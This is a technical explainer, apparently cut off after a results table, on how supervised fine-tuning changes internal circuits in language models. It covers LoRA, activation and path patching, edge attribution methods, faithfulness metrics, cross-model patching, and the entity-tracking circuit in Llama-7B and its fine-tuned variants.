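# How supervised fine-tuning changes internal circuits in language models, and the effect of training data volume

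## Fine-tuning, circuits and the methods that find them

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the further training of an existing language model, called the base model, on example inputs paired with the outputs it should produce. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant, or to make a model better at a narrower task, such as arithmetic or writing database queries. Measuring how much the model's performance improves is much easier than finding out how the training changed its internal computation. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms a network has learned, studies these internal changes. For a handful of simple tasks, researchers in this field have identified which parts of a model perform the task and how those parts connect, so they can compare them before and after fine-tuning.

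### Training on examples

An SFT dataset consists of pairs $(x, y)$, where the input $x$ and the output $y$ are both sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token of $y$ the model gives a probability, based on the input and the output tokens before it. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

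where $\Phi$ stands for the model's weights. With the sign flipped this is the cross-entropy loss on the output tokens. A correct token with probability 0.5 costs about 0.69, and one with probability 0.9 costs about 0.11. The input tokens contribute no term of their own. Nor does the objective contain anything about how the model should arrive at its answer: any change to the weights that makes the right tokens more probable lowers the loss, whether it sharpens an existing computation or builds another. The number of distinct pairs is the data volume. Going over the same pairs again adds training steps but no data.

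Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, so keeping a separate copy for each task takes a lot of storage. To address this, Hu and colleagues proposed low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W$ and learns an addition $BA$, so that $W$ becomes $W + BA$. If $W$ is $d \times k$, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with the rank $r$ far smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model. The addition can change the matrix's output in at most $r$ directions.

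LoRA and full fine-tuning change a model in different ways. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA-trained matrices contain "intruder dimensions", which are prominent new directions unlike the prominent ones in the pretrained matrix. These were absent from fully fine-tuned models and from a LoRA run at the very high rank of 2,048. According to the review *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), LoRA models also stay closer to the base model's output probabilities after instruction tuning, while full fine-tuning fits the training data more tightly. Findings about circuits under one method therefore need to be checked under the other.

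### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. Each token position has a vector called the residual stream, which starts out as the token's embedding (its entry in a learned table of vectors). Layers add to this vector. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, each layer makes two additions, leaving normalisation aside:

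$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard formula converts them into probabilities.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted average of the information there, and adds a transformed version to the stream at the current position. Its query and key matrices determine which positions it attends to, and its value and output matrices determine what it adds to the stream. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model and the one usually studied in circuit research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

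An MLP block (also called a feed-forward block) works on one position at a time. It projects the vector at that position into a larger space, applies a non-linear function to each entry, and projects the result back. Researchers often think of these blocks as memories that retrieve content associated with a pattern in the input.

Everything enters the stream by addition, so the input to each component is the sum of the outputs of the components before it. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph. The nodes are usually heads and MLP blocks, but they can be finer units, such as neurons or the features of a sparse autoencoder (a separate model trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features). An edge runs from each node to every later node it feeds. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small.

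### A circuit in GPT-2 small

A circuit is a small part of this graph that accounts for most of the model's behaviour on one task. The best-known example is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", the indirect object. A person could do this by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice, and giving the one that is left.

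The circuit Wang and colleagues found does roughly that with 26 heads in seven classes. Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John", attend to the first, and pass on its position. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns attention away from "John". Name Mover Heads then attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. A component's role is what it does in the circuit, such as marking a repeated name or copying a name to the output.

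The circuit also includes Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the correct answer's score, perhaps limiting confident mistakes. Backup Name Mover Heads contribute little until researchers disable the regular Name Mover Heads, after which they perform the same function.

### Activation patching

Large activations are poor evidence for a role, since a later layer may cancel them. Researchers intervene instead. In activation patching they replace an activation in one run of the model with its value from another run, and watch what happens to the output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs. On the indirect-object task, with invented numbers, it goes like this:

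1. Run the model on the clean prompt, in which John gives the drink, and store the activations. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is 3.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt in which Mary gives the drink, so that "John" becomes the right answer. The same difference is now −1.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one head's output with the stored clean value and let everything after it recompute. The difference comes out at 2.

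The patch has restored

$$\frac{2 - (-1)}{3 - (-1)} = \frac{3}{4}$$

or 75% of the gap between the corrupted and the clean run. Repeating the third run for every head gives a map of the heads that matter for this contrast. Components that handle anything the two prompts have in common (both are English, both have two names and a shop) will not appear on it.

The choice of metric also affects the results. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, favour the logit difference because components contribute to it more or less additively. Probabilities are less suitable because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. Accuracy depends on the scoring rule. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranked the indirect object above the subject in 99.3% of cases, whereas *Reading Task Failure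 Off the Activations* (2026) gives an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model and task, most likely because it requires the right name to rank above every other token, not just the other name.

Patching can also be done in the other direction. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two results can differ. Suppose a component C works only if A and B both supply the right signal. Restoring A alone then achieves nothing, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either signal is enough for C, restoring A alone restores the behaviour, but corrupting A alone does not break it. The backup heads are a real example of this second case. When Wang and colleagues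 disabled all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, so a researcher who tested only necessity would have concluded that these heads hardly matter.

A sufficiency test can miss earlier components that the model needs. A late component's activation in the clean run already reflects all the earlier clean computation, so restoring it can recover the answer even if the model needed a dozen earlier heads to produce that component's input. In cross-model patching, the stored activation comes from a different model given the same input.

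### Ablation and path patching

Ablation removes a component's contribution without needing a matched second prompt. The crude version sets the component's output to zero. Zero is an arbitrary value, though, and later components may rely on the usual average as a constant, so zeroing can break the model for reasons unrelated to the task. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with its average over a set of inputs. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences in which three unrelated names replaced the original two, one of which occurred twice. A head's averaged output still carries the information that a name comes next, but not which name it is or that one of the original names was repeated.

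Ablation and ordinary patching don't show which component feeds which, because changing a head's output changes it for everything downstream. Path patching confines the change to chosen routes. The researcher picks a sender and a receiver, recomputes the receiver's input as if only the direct connection from the sender carried the other prompt's value, and then runs the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues used this method to work backwards. They first found three heads in layers 9 and 10, the Name Movers, that directly raised the logit difference. They then found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that fed the Name Movers' queries, and then the heads that fed those four. The extra work seems to have been worthwhile, because Zhang and Nanda picked up only one of the three Name Movers when they patched whole heads one at a time on this task and scored by logit difference.

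Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths, and their smallest example shows the idea well. Take a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the stream. Written out in full, with a separate label for each copy of the input, it computes

$$f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

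Normally all four copies are the same. Replacing only $x_3$ with another input tests the claim that $f_1$ does not use $f_0$'s output. If the claim is right, the result does not change. Patching $f_0$ as a whole would also change $x_1$, so it would not isolate $f_0$'s effect on $f_1$.

### Edge attribution patching

Testing every edge by intervention takes at least one model run per edge, which means more than 32,000 runs per prompt in GPT-2 small and far more in a larger model. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) replaced those runs with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect.

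The estimate rests on a fact from calculus. If a smooth function $L$ depends on a vector $a$, then a small change $\delta$ in $a$ changes $L$ by about $\delta^\top \nabla_a L$, the first-order term of its Taylor expansion. Now let $z_u$ be the output of component $u$ on the clean prompt $s$ and $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted prompt. Corrupting the edge from $u$ to $v$ shifts the input of $v$ by exactly $z'_u - z_u$, because that input is a sum. In Hanna and colleagues' notation, the expected change in the loss is therefore

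$$\text{EAP}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L(s)$$

where $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $v$'s input, and the loss can simply be minus the logit difference. Two forward passes supply all the outputs, and one backward pass, the routine step of neural network training, supplies all the gradients. Scoring 32,491 edges is then a matter of multiplication. A researcher keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores and calls the result the circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the same formula for whole components, with the component's own activation in place of the edge.

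But swapping one prompt for another is not a small change, so the estimate can be far off. In a small model that completes Python documentation strings, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores correlated only weakly with the effects of real patching ($R^2 = 0.27$) and overstated them by roughly a factor of two. EAP was still better than the leading automated method of the time at recovering hand-found circuits on two of three tasks, which suggests that a rough ranking can be good enough to pick out the important edges.

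EAP does worst where the gradient is flat. Suppose the loss is $\max(0, a)$ for some activation $a$, which is −1 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one. Real patching raises the loss from 0 to 1. But the gradient at −1 is zero, so the EAP score is $2 \times 0 = 0$ and the edge looks irrelevant. Hanna and colleagues fixed this with integrated gradients, an older technique for attributing a prediction to its inputs. Their variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over $m$ points on the line between the two prompts' embeddings, $e'$ (corrupted) and $e$ (clean):

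$$\text{EAP-IG}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)$$

They settled on $m = 5$. If the activation in the toy case moves evenly along that line, the five points are 0.6, 0.2, −0.2, −0.6 and −1, and the gradients there are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average gradient is 0.4, so the score is $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$, close to the true change of 1.

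Averaging also lets researchers use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Plain EAP gives every edge a score of zero with this measure, because at the clean prompt the model's output is compared with itself, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that KL divergence is also often used to evaluate finished circuits. This is convenient, but it means researchers use the same measure to select the edges and to evaluate the resulting circuit.

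EAP-IG improves on EAP but does not match actual patching on every task. On subject-verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP's circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 edges, a problem EAP-IG avoided. On the indirect-object task, scored by logit difference, both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits built from actual patching scores soon passed 80%. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) later compared methods on the benchmark *MIB* and found that attribution methods, along with methods that learn which parts of the model to mask, located circuits best.

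### Scoring and comparing circuits

The usual test of a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and see how much performance is left. If $F(M)$ is the full model's score on the task and $F(C)$ the score of the circuit by itself, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(C)}{F(M)}$$

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) uses this ratio with accuracy as $F$ and mean ablation of the heads outside the circuit. The indirect-object circuit reaches 87% when $F$ is the logit difference.

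Papers compute faithfulness differently, so their percentages can't be compared without some conversion. Hanna and colleagues subtract the corrupted-prompt score from both the circuit's and the model's scores before taking the ratio. For a model with a clean score of 3 and a corrupted score of −1, a circuit that scores 2 is 67% faithful by the plain ratio and 75% by theirs. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses $1 - |F(M) - F(C)|/F(M)$, which lowers a circuit's score for outperforming the model. With a circuit at 66% accuracy and a full model at 60%, the plain ratio is 1.1 and this formula gives 0.9.

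A circuit can be highly faithful and still be incomplete. If a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and either can produce the answer, each is perfectly faithful alone but leaves out the other. Wang, Variengien and colleagues checked for this by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. For most sets of heads, the two still performed similarly. But a deliberate search found sets whose removal left a gap of 3.09 in logit difference, 87% of the model's original score, because something outside the circuit could still do the task.

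To compare two circuits, researchers commonly use Jaccard similarity, the number of items the circuits share divided by the number found in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The items can be nodes or edges. Two circuits of 100 edges each, with 50 in common, score only 50/150, or 0.33. Edge scores also tend to be lower than node scores because there are many more edges on which two circuits can differ. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for different tasks in the same model and found node similarities of at least 0.25, but edge similarities that were often only 0.05 to 0.15.

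Moderate overlap between two circuits is a poor guide to whether one can replace the other. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category ("diamonds" are "gems") had a node similarity of 0.58. The category circuit was 61% faithful on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit was only 20% faithful on the category task. A symmetric similarity score cannot capture that difference, and Hanna and colleagues advise measuring faithfulness separately.

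All of these tools work on both a base model and its fine-tuned version. Researchers who have applied them to both disagree about whether a model that improves at a behaviour after SFT is running the old computation better or running a new one. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthens a mechanism the base model already has. Wang, Hu and colleagues, who studied arithmetic tasks that their base models did badly, report that the components mostly remain while the connections between them change considerably.

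## What it means for a circuit to survive fine-tuning

These two conclusions can both be right, because "the circuit is preserved" can refer to five different things: the circuit's components, the edges between them, the role of each component, the representations passed along the edges, and the inputs on which the model uses the circuit. Fine-tuning could change any one of these and leave the rest alone, so each needs its own test.

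| Claim | Test | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Same components | Run the base model's circuit, unchanged, in the fine-tuned model | Faithfulness drops sharply |
| Same edges | Rediscover the circuit in the fine-tuned model and compare the edges | Overlap is lower than between two searches in the same model |
| Same roles | Patch components with activations from counterfactual inputs | The same patch now changes the answer differently |
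| Same representations | Compare activations or features on the same inputs | The directions, or the information they carry, differ |
| Same conditions and strength of use | Measure the circuit's effect across many kinds of input | The circuit acts on different inputs, or contributes more or less |

For the first test, Prakash and colleagues compared the base circuit with ten random sets of heads of the same size. The random sets scored close to zero, so performance on the task depends on which heads are included. A high score means that the old components are still enough for most of the performance, but the model may also have gained new ones. Prakash and colleagues did find larger circuits when they searched again. The score also doesn't show whether the edges, the connections between components, have changed. Their circuit was a set of heads at particular token positions, with every MLP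 block left in place, so all the connections among those parts stayed open, including any that fine-tuning had created.

The edge test needs the same search method, prompts, metric and circuit size in both models. It also needs a baseline, because circuits with different edges can carry out the same mechanism, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues. The paper describes the first step in finding circuits by hand as choosing a behaviour that the model performs well, so that the mechanism is reliably present. A base model that gets most sums wrong doesn't meet this condition and may have no working circuit to preserve, in which case comparing edges means little.

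A circuit's edges can change while the model's behaviour stays much the same. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains a model further so that a smaller circuit is sufficient for the behaviour. It does this by repeatedly removing edges and using LoRA and self-distillation (training a model on its own outputs). The resulting circuit usually has fewer edges than one found by searching the untouched model at comparable accuracy. Ordinary SFT does not train for smaller circuits, so this result shows only that rewiring is possible.

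To test a role, the researcher changes one piece of information at a time. Suppose a prompt puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asks what Box X contains. A second prompt puts a book, a cup and a computer in Boxes A, B and C, and asks about Box C. Prakash and colleagues patch heads with activations from the second prompt while the model runs on the first. The answer becomes "computer" if the heads carry the object itself, or "cross", the third object in the first prompt, if they carry the object's position. Repeating the patches in the fine-tuned model shows whether the heads still carry the same information. The test covers only the roles the researcher has thought of.

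The fifth claim matters because a fine-tuned model could keep every circuit of its base model and still behave differently, by using them at different moments. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this on nine pairs of base and reasoning models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They found vectors that induce particular reasoning behaviours in the base model, and added a classifier that decides when to apply each one. These hybrids closed about 76% of the performance gap when the reasoning model had been trained with reinforcement learning, but only 11% when it had been trained with SFT on another model's output. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that this kind of SFT installs new mechanisms. The 11% is weaker evidence that mechanisms were missing before SFT than the 76% is that they were present before reinforcement learning, since a single vector may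 be too crude to activate an existing mechanism.

Strength of use is hard to tell apart from new machinery. *TuCo* (2025) measures how much fine-tuning contributes to an individual response by giving layer $l$ of both models the same hidden state $x_l$ and subtracting:

$$\text{FTC}_l = f^{\text{FT}}(x_l, l) - f^{\text{PT}}(x_l, l)$$

Here $f^{\text{FT}}$ and $f^{\text{PT}}$ are what the fine-tuned and pretrained layers add to the residual stream. The measure gives the size of the change on a given prompt, but it doesn't distinguish new circuits from changes to old ones. The informal derivation assumes that the fine-tuned model consists of the old circuits plus some new ones, so that the subtraction leaves only the new ones. If fine-tuning instead doubled an old circuit's output $c$, the difference would be $c$, the same as if it had added a new circuit with output $c$.

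### A two-dimensional example

Let a head compute a number $x$, say how strongly the prompt points to "Mary", and write it into a two-dimensional residual stream along the vector $u$. A later component reads the stream along the vector $r$. Its readout is

$$y = r^\top (x u) = x \, (r^\top u)$$

In the base model $u$ and $r$ are both $(1,0)$, so $r^\top u = 1$ and $y = x$.

Now suppose fine-tuning turns both vectors to $(0,1)$. The product $r^\top u$ is still 1 and the output is still $x$. The component, the edge and the role are unchanged, but the new $u$ has cosine similarity 0 with the old one. If fine-tuning turns only one of the vectors, the product is 0, so the edge carries nothing and the function breaks, even though the head still computes $x$ correctly. When that vector is $r$, the head's representation of $x$ is also unchanged.

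Each of the remaining claims can also fail while the others hold. A different head could take over writing $x$ along the old $u$, which changes only the component. According to *Circuit Condensation*, fine-tuning can preserve a circuit's function while the heads change. The original head could write some other quantity along the old $u$, which changes its role. Or it could start to write $x$ only when the prompt is a question, which changes the conditions of use.

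The case in which both vectors turn is an instance of a general result. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study networks with two layers of weights and no non-linear functions, whose output is $W_2 W_1 x$ for an input vector $x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, the replacement

$$W_1 \to Q W_1, \qquad W_2 \to W_2 Q^{-1}$$

leaves the output exactly as it was, because $Q^{-1}Q$ cancels, while every hidden activation $h$ becomes $Qh$. In the example above, $Q$ is a quarter turn.

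Their analysis also explains why measures of similarity can disagree. A common way to compare representations is to collect the activations for many inputs in a matrix $H$ and compute $H^\top H$, which records how similar each input's activation is to every other's. If $Q$ is a rotation, then

$$(QH)^\top (QH) = H^\top Q^\top Q H = H^\top H$$

so this measure finds no change at all where the cosine between old and new directions is 0. If $Q$ stretches one axis, the pattern of similarities changes too, and the output still does not. "The same representation" can therefore mean the same directions or the same pattern of similarities, and a study has to specify which.

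Real fine-tuning probably can't change representations this freely. Many components read the residual stream, and if a feature's direction rotated, every component that uses the feature would have to change to match. Braun and colleagues also found that networks must use representations that reflect the task if their output is to be robust to noise in the weights, but not if they only need to tolerate noisy inputs or generalise well.

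The gradients give another reason for doubt. With a squared error $L = \frac{1}{2}(y - t)^2$ for a target $t$, they are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = (y - t)\,x\,r, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r} = (y - t)\,x\,u$$

Gradient descent moves each vector only along the direction of the other. If both start at $(1,0)$, plain gradient descent can make them grow or shrink but never turn. Turning requires another influence, such as a second feature that is active on the same inputs. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) derives the version with many features. Training pulls the active features and the current task's readout towards each other, while the readouts for earlier tasks stay where they were. One would therefore expect $u$ and the readout to turn together on the fine-tuning task. For an older task, only $u$ turns, which may appear as forgetting.

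Masip and colleagues call this second case readout misalignment, and distinguish it from the loss of the information itself. If the turned feature still has a direction to itself, a new readout along that direction restores the function. If it has turned towards another feature, the two interfere. They measure this with the feature's allocated capacity,

$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i^\top \phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i^\top \phi_j)^2}$$

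where $\phi_i$ is the vector of feature $i$. For two perpendicular unit vectors $C_i = 1$. If one turns 45 degrees towards the other, their product is 0.71, its square is 0.5, and $C_i$ falls to $1/1.5$, or 0.67. Masip and colleagues tried the repair on an image classifier that had learned five tasks in sequence. New readouts recovered the accuracy on the first task but did little for the others, which suggests that those features had mostly faded.

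### What cross-model patching can prove

In the two-dimensional example, when only $u$ has turned, the fine-tuned head writes $(0, x)$. The base model reads along $(1,0)$, so it outputs 0 when cross-model patching gives it this vector. The fine-tuned model also still reads along $(1,0)$, so it outputs $x$ when patched with the base head's $(x, 0)$.

| What fine-tuning turned | Fine-tuned model's output | Fine-tuned activation in base model | Base activation in fine-tuned model |
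|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $x$ | $x$ | $x$ |
| Both $u$ and $r$ | $x$ | 0 | 0 |
| Only $u$ | 0 | 0 | $x$ |
| Only $r$ | 0 | $x$ | 0 |

A patch from the fine-tuned model into the base model can therefore fail either because fine-tuning has broken the function or because it has preserved the function perfectly in new directions. The fine-tuned model's own output can distinguish these cases, as can the reverse patch. A successful patch means that the base model's later layers can use the fine-tuned activation, but the fine-tuned model's later layers may now use it differently, as the last row shows.

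An improvement after patching also doesn't prove that the fine-tuned representation is better. Suppose training doubles $u$ to $(2,0)$ and halves $r$ to $(0.5, 0)$. The fine-tuned model still outputs $x$, as the base model does, but patching its activation into the base model produces $2x$. If $2x$ outweighs some competing signal, the patched base model will answer more questions correctly, even though fine-tuning has added no information.

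The location of the patch also affects what a result shows. As in patching within one model, success at a late component may be due to earlier components, so it does not necessarily identify the weights that training changed. *Weight Patching* (2026) therefore uses cross-model patching to trace where a signal flows after an earlier component has written it, and swaps weights to look for the source. Patching a head that writes directly to the logits also tests very little of how the receiving model reads the signal. In the entity-tracking study, the most effective patch was on heads of this kind. Prakash and colleagues also got a gain from patching heads whose output other heads have to read, which is better evidence that the two models share representations.

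Model stitching allows for rotations by training a map from one model's activations to the other's. If both vectors have rotated, a map from $(0,1)$ back to $(1,0)$ makes the patch succeed. A fixed map cannot add information that the source model lacks, so *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) counts two representations as functionally similar only if a map works in each direction.

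But trained maps succeed too easily. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that in small image networks, stitching a late layer of the sender to a much earlier layer of the receiver could still give high accuracy. They suspect that the map produces an activation that happens to give the right result but differs from the one the receiver normally gets. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, even stitched clustered random noise into image classifiers successfully, presumably because knowing the cluster is enough to pick the class. Patching without a map is a stricter test because its successes don't depend on anything a map has learned, though it can miss a function that has moved to new directions.

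### The elephant and the Scrabble score

So far each feature has had one readout. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of notes on LessWrong, describes a model in which circuits read the same activations in different ways. The model represents a thousand animals as directions in a fifty-dimensional space, whose dimensions stand for attributes such as size and furriness. Circuits that look up facts about elephants read the elephant direction. Others read only size, which the model also uses for houses. Bushnaq argues that no single list of features describes both kinds of circuit simply.

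In a comment in *All of Lucius Bushnaq's Comments + Replies*, Adam Newgas considers how fine-tuning might change a feature. In his example, the fine-tuning data teach the model how many points each animal's name is worth in Scrabble. The model might fit a new attribute into the activations, so that "elephant" becomes grey, big, a mammal and high-scoring. The old circuit for "elephants are afraid of mice" still uses grey, big and mammal, because the new data contain nothing about fear. Circuits that form during fine-tuning may also use the score, so it is unclear whether "elephant" is still the same feature.

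Suppose the old elephant vector is a unit vector $e$, and fine-tuning changes it to $e + 0.5s$, where $s$ is a perpendicular unit vector for the Scrabble score. The cosine between old and new is $1/\sqrt{1.25}$, or 0.89, which many researchers would call a match. The mice circuit reads along $e$ and gets 1 from either vector. A new circuit that reads along $0.8(e + 0.5s)$ gets 1 from the new vector and 0.8 from the old. A circuit that reads only the score gets 0 from the old vector. Patching the fine-tuned activation into the base model would work perfectly, because the base model has only the old readouts. Patching the base activation into the fine-tuned model would leave the mice circuit intact but remove the score circuit's input.

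Whether it is the same feature therefore depends on which circuit reads it: it is the same for the mice circuit but not for the score circuit. Newgas thinks the difficulty is worst in a model that has no notion of an elephant beyond its attributes. If there were a separate elephant component, old and new circuits could both use it, but training could still shift that component slightly to reduce interference with newly learned features, and old circuits might keep reading the old direction. A sparse autoencoder that put both versions under one label would hide this. Bushnaq suggests starting with the circuits and inferring the features from the directions those circuits read and write. The example is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how often fine-tuning produces such splits.

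### Explaining the change

Most of these tests compare a description of the base model with a description of the fine-tuned one. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison is not enough. An explanation of the fine-tuned model alone cannot separate what fine-tuning added from what was already there. Comparing it with an explanation of the base model gives a list of differences, but some will have no effect on the behaviour, and others would have resulted from any fine-tuning. To explain the change in behaviour, researchers have to show which differences cause it and that this particular training produced them.

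They propose ten standards. Researchers should measure both models in the same way, locate the change in specific parts of the network, and tie it to the behaviour that shifted. The finding should hold across paraphrases and random seeds, and should not appear after a placebo fine-tune on other data. Intervening on those parts should change the behaviour and offer a way to control it without much harm to the model's other behaviour. Researchers should also establish when in training the change began, keep records of data and settings, and state which claims are causal and which are only correlational.

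Their main test case is a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned with LoRA on harmful medical advice. On 93 prompts describing emergencies, the share of answers recommending urgent care fell from 29.0% to 10.8%. A placebo model, fine-tuned on correct advice, scored 36.6%, not significantly different from the base model. The activations of the base and harmful-advice models differed most at layer 22 of 24. When Ciaperoni and colleagues patched the base model's activations into the harmful-advice model at that layer, the rate rose to 22.6%, recovering about 65% of the drop. The reverse patch lowered the base model's rate to 10.8%. A patch at layer 3 did not help, and the layer-22 patch did not raise the placebo model's rate.

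This is much stronger evidence than a list of differences, particularly because the patch works in both directions. It is less convincing as evidence that layer 22 is special. Only two layers follow it, so the patch replaces the result of nearly all the model's computation. After a patch at layer 3, the later fine-tuned layers can reintroduce the change. Layers between the two would have been better controls. Ciaperoni and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the last layer, where a patch trivially reproduces the base model's output. In three larger models the activations differed most at that layer, so the team patched earlier ones instead.

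A second experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B, illustrates why a placebo is needed. Adding "but it's probably something serious" to the prompts made the base model recommend urgent care more often, but had almost no effect on a version fine-tuned on bad medical advice. It also had no significant effect on a placebo model fine-tuned on creative writing, so fine-tuning itself, rather than the medical data, may explain the lost sensitivity. With 93 prompts, this is only suggestive. The 95% interval for the effect was −4.3 to 12.9 percentage points for the placebo and 2.2 to 17.2 for the base model, so the placebo may have kept much of the original sensitivity.

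The argument does not hold in every case. When both $u$ and $r$ turn, accurate explanations of the two models differ completely but the behaviour does not change, so a difference between explanations can fail to explain anything. But when only $u$ turns, anyone who knows both vectors in both models can work out why the output fell to 0. Comparing complete causal explanations then accounts for the change in behaviour, though not for why training turned $u$. Researchers have only partial explanations of language models, and for these the demand for interventions and placebos seems right. The standard on timing is the only one that Ciaperoni and colleagues do not meet in their main case. They examined no checkpoints from the middle of fine-tuning, so they cannot tell whether the difference at layer 22 appeared before the drop in urgent-care advice or along with it.

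## Evidence that the same components keep the same roles

Of the five claims, those about components and roles have the most direct evidence for preservation. In the best-known study, published in February 2024, Prakash and colleagues traced one entity-tracking circuit from a base model into three fine-tuned versions of it.

### A circuit for finding objects in boxes

Each prompt lists seven objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and so on) and ends with "Box F contains the". The correct next word is "apple", and guessing among the seven objects gives an accuracy of 0.14. Prakash and colleagues put the object before the box in the list but after it in the final sentence, so that the model couldn't find an earlier "Box F contains the" and copy the next word.

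The base model is Llama-7B, and the other three are fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on user-shared chatbot conversations, and Goat-7B was trained with LoRA on synthetic arithmetic problems. Prakash and colleagues made FLoat-7B by full fine-tuning on the same problems. Training on the arithmetic data raised accuracy on the box task from 0.66 to 0.82, even though the data contain no boxes.

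Path patching, working backwards from the output, produced a circuit of 72 heads in Llama, counting a head once for each token position at which it acts. Information passes through four groups:

1. Structure Readers act at the earlier mention of the queried box, here the "F" in "The apple is in Box F", and gather information from that part of the list.
2. Position Detectors act at the "F" in the question and pick up where in the list the right object stands.
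3. Position Transmitters carry this position to the last token.
4. Value Fetchers, which also act at the last token, use the position to attend to "apple" and raise its logit.

Prakash and colleagues assigned the roles using counterfactual prompts like the pair of box prompts described earlier. For each hypothesis about what a group carries (the object, the box label or the position), they trained a mask to pick out the heads whose patched activations produced the predicted answer. All 40 Value Fetchers carried the object, while 14 of the 20 Position Detectors and 5 of the 7 Position Transmitters carried the position. No group mainly carried the label. The three tests did not show the Structure Readers carrying any of this information, so their name describes only what they attend to.

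Llama therefore seems to find "apple" by its place in the list, probably something like "the third object-and-box pair". The position patch still worked when the counterfactual prompt had extra words between object and box (accuracy 0.38). It worked less well with an extra pair at the start (0.25), and hardly at all when the relevant pair named the box before the object (0.16).

The same patches had the same kinds of effect in Vicuna, Goat and FLoat, so the heads kept their roles. The Value Fetchers also improved, by about 20% in Goat.

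### One result, two descriptions

To test whether the old components still do the work, Prakash and colleagues ran Llama's 72 heads alone in each fine-tuned model.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Full model | Llama's circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic (LoRA) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
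| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic (full) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

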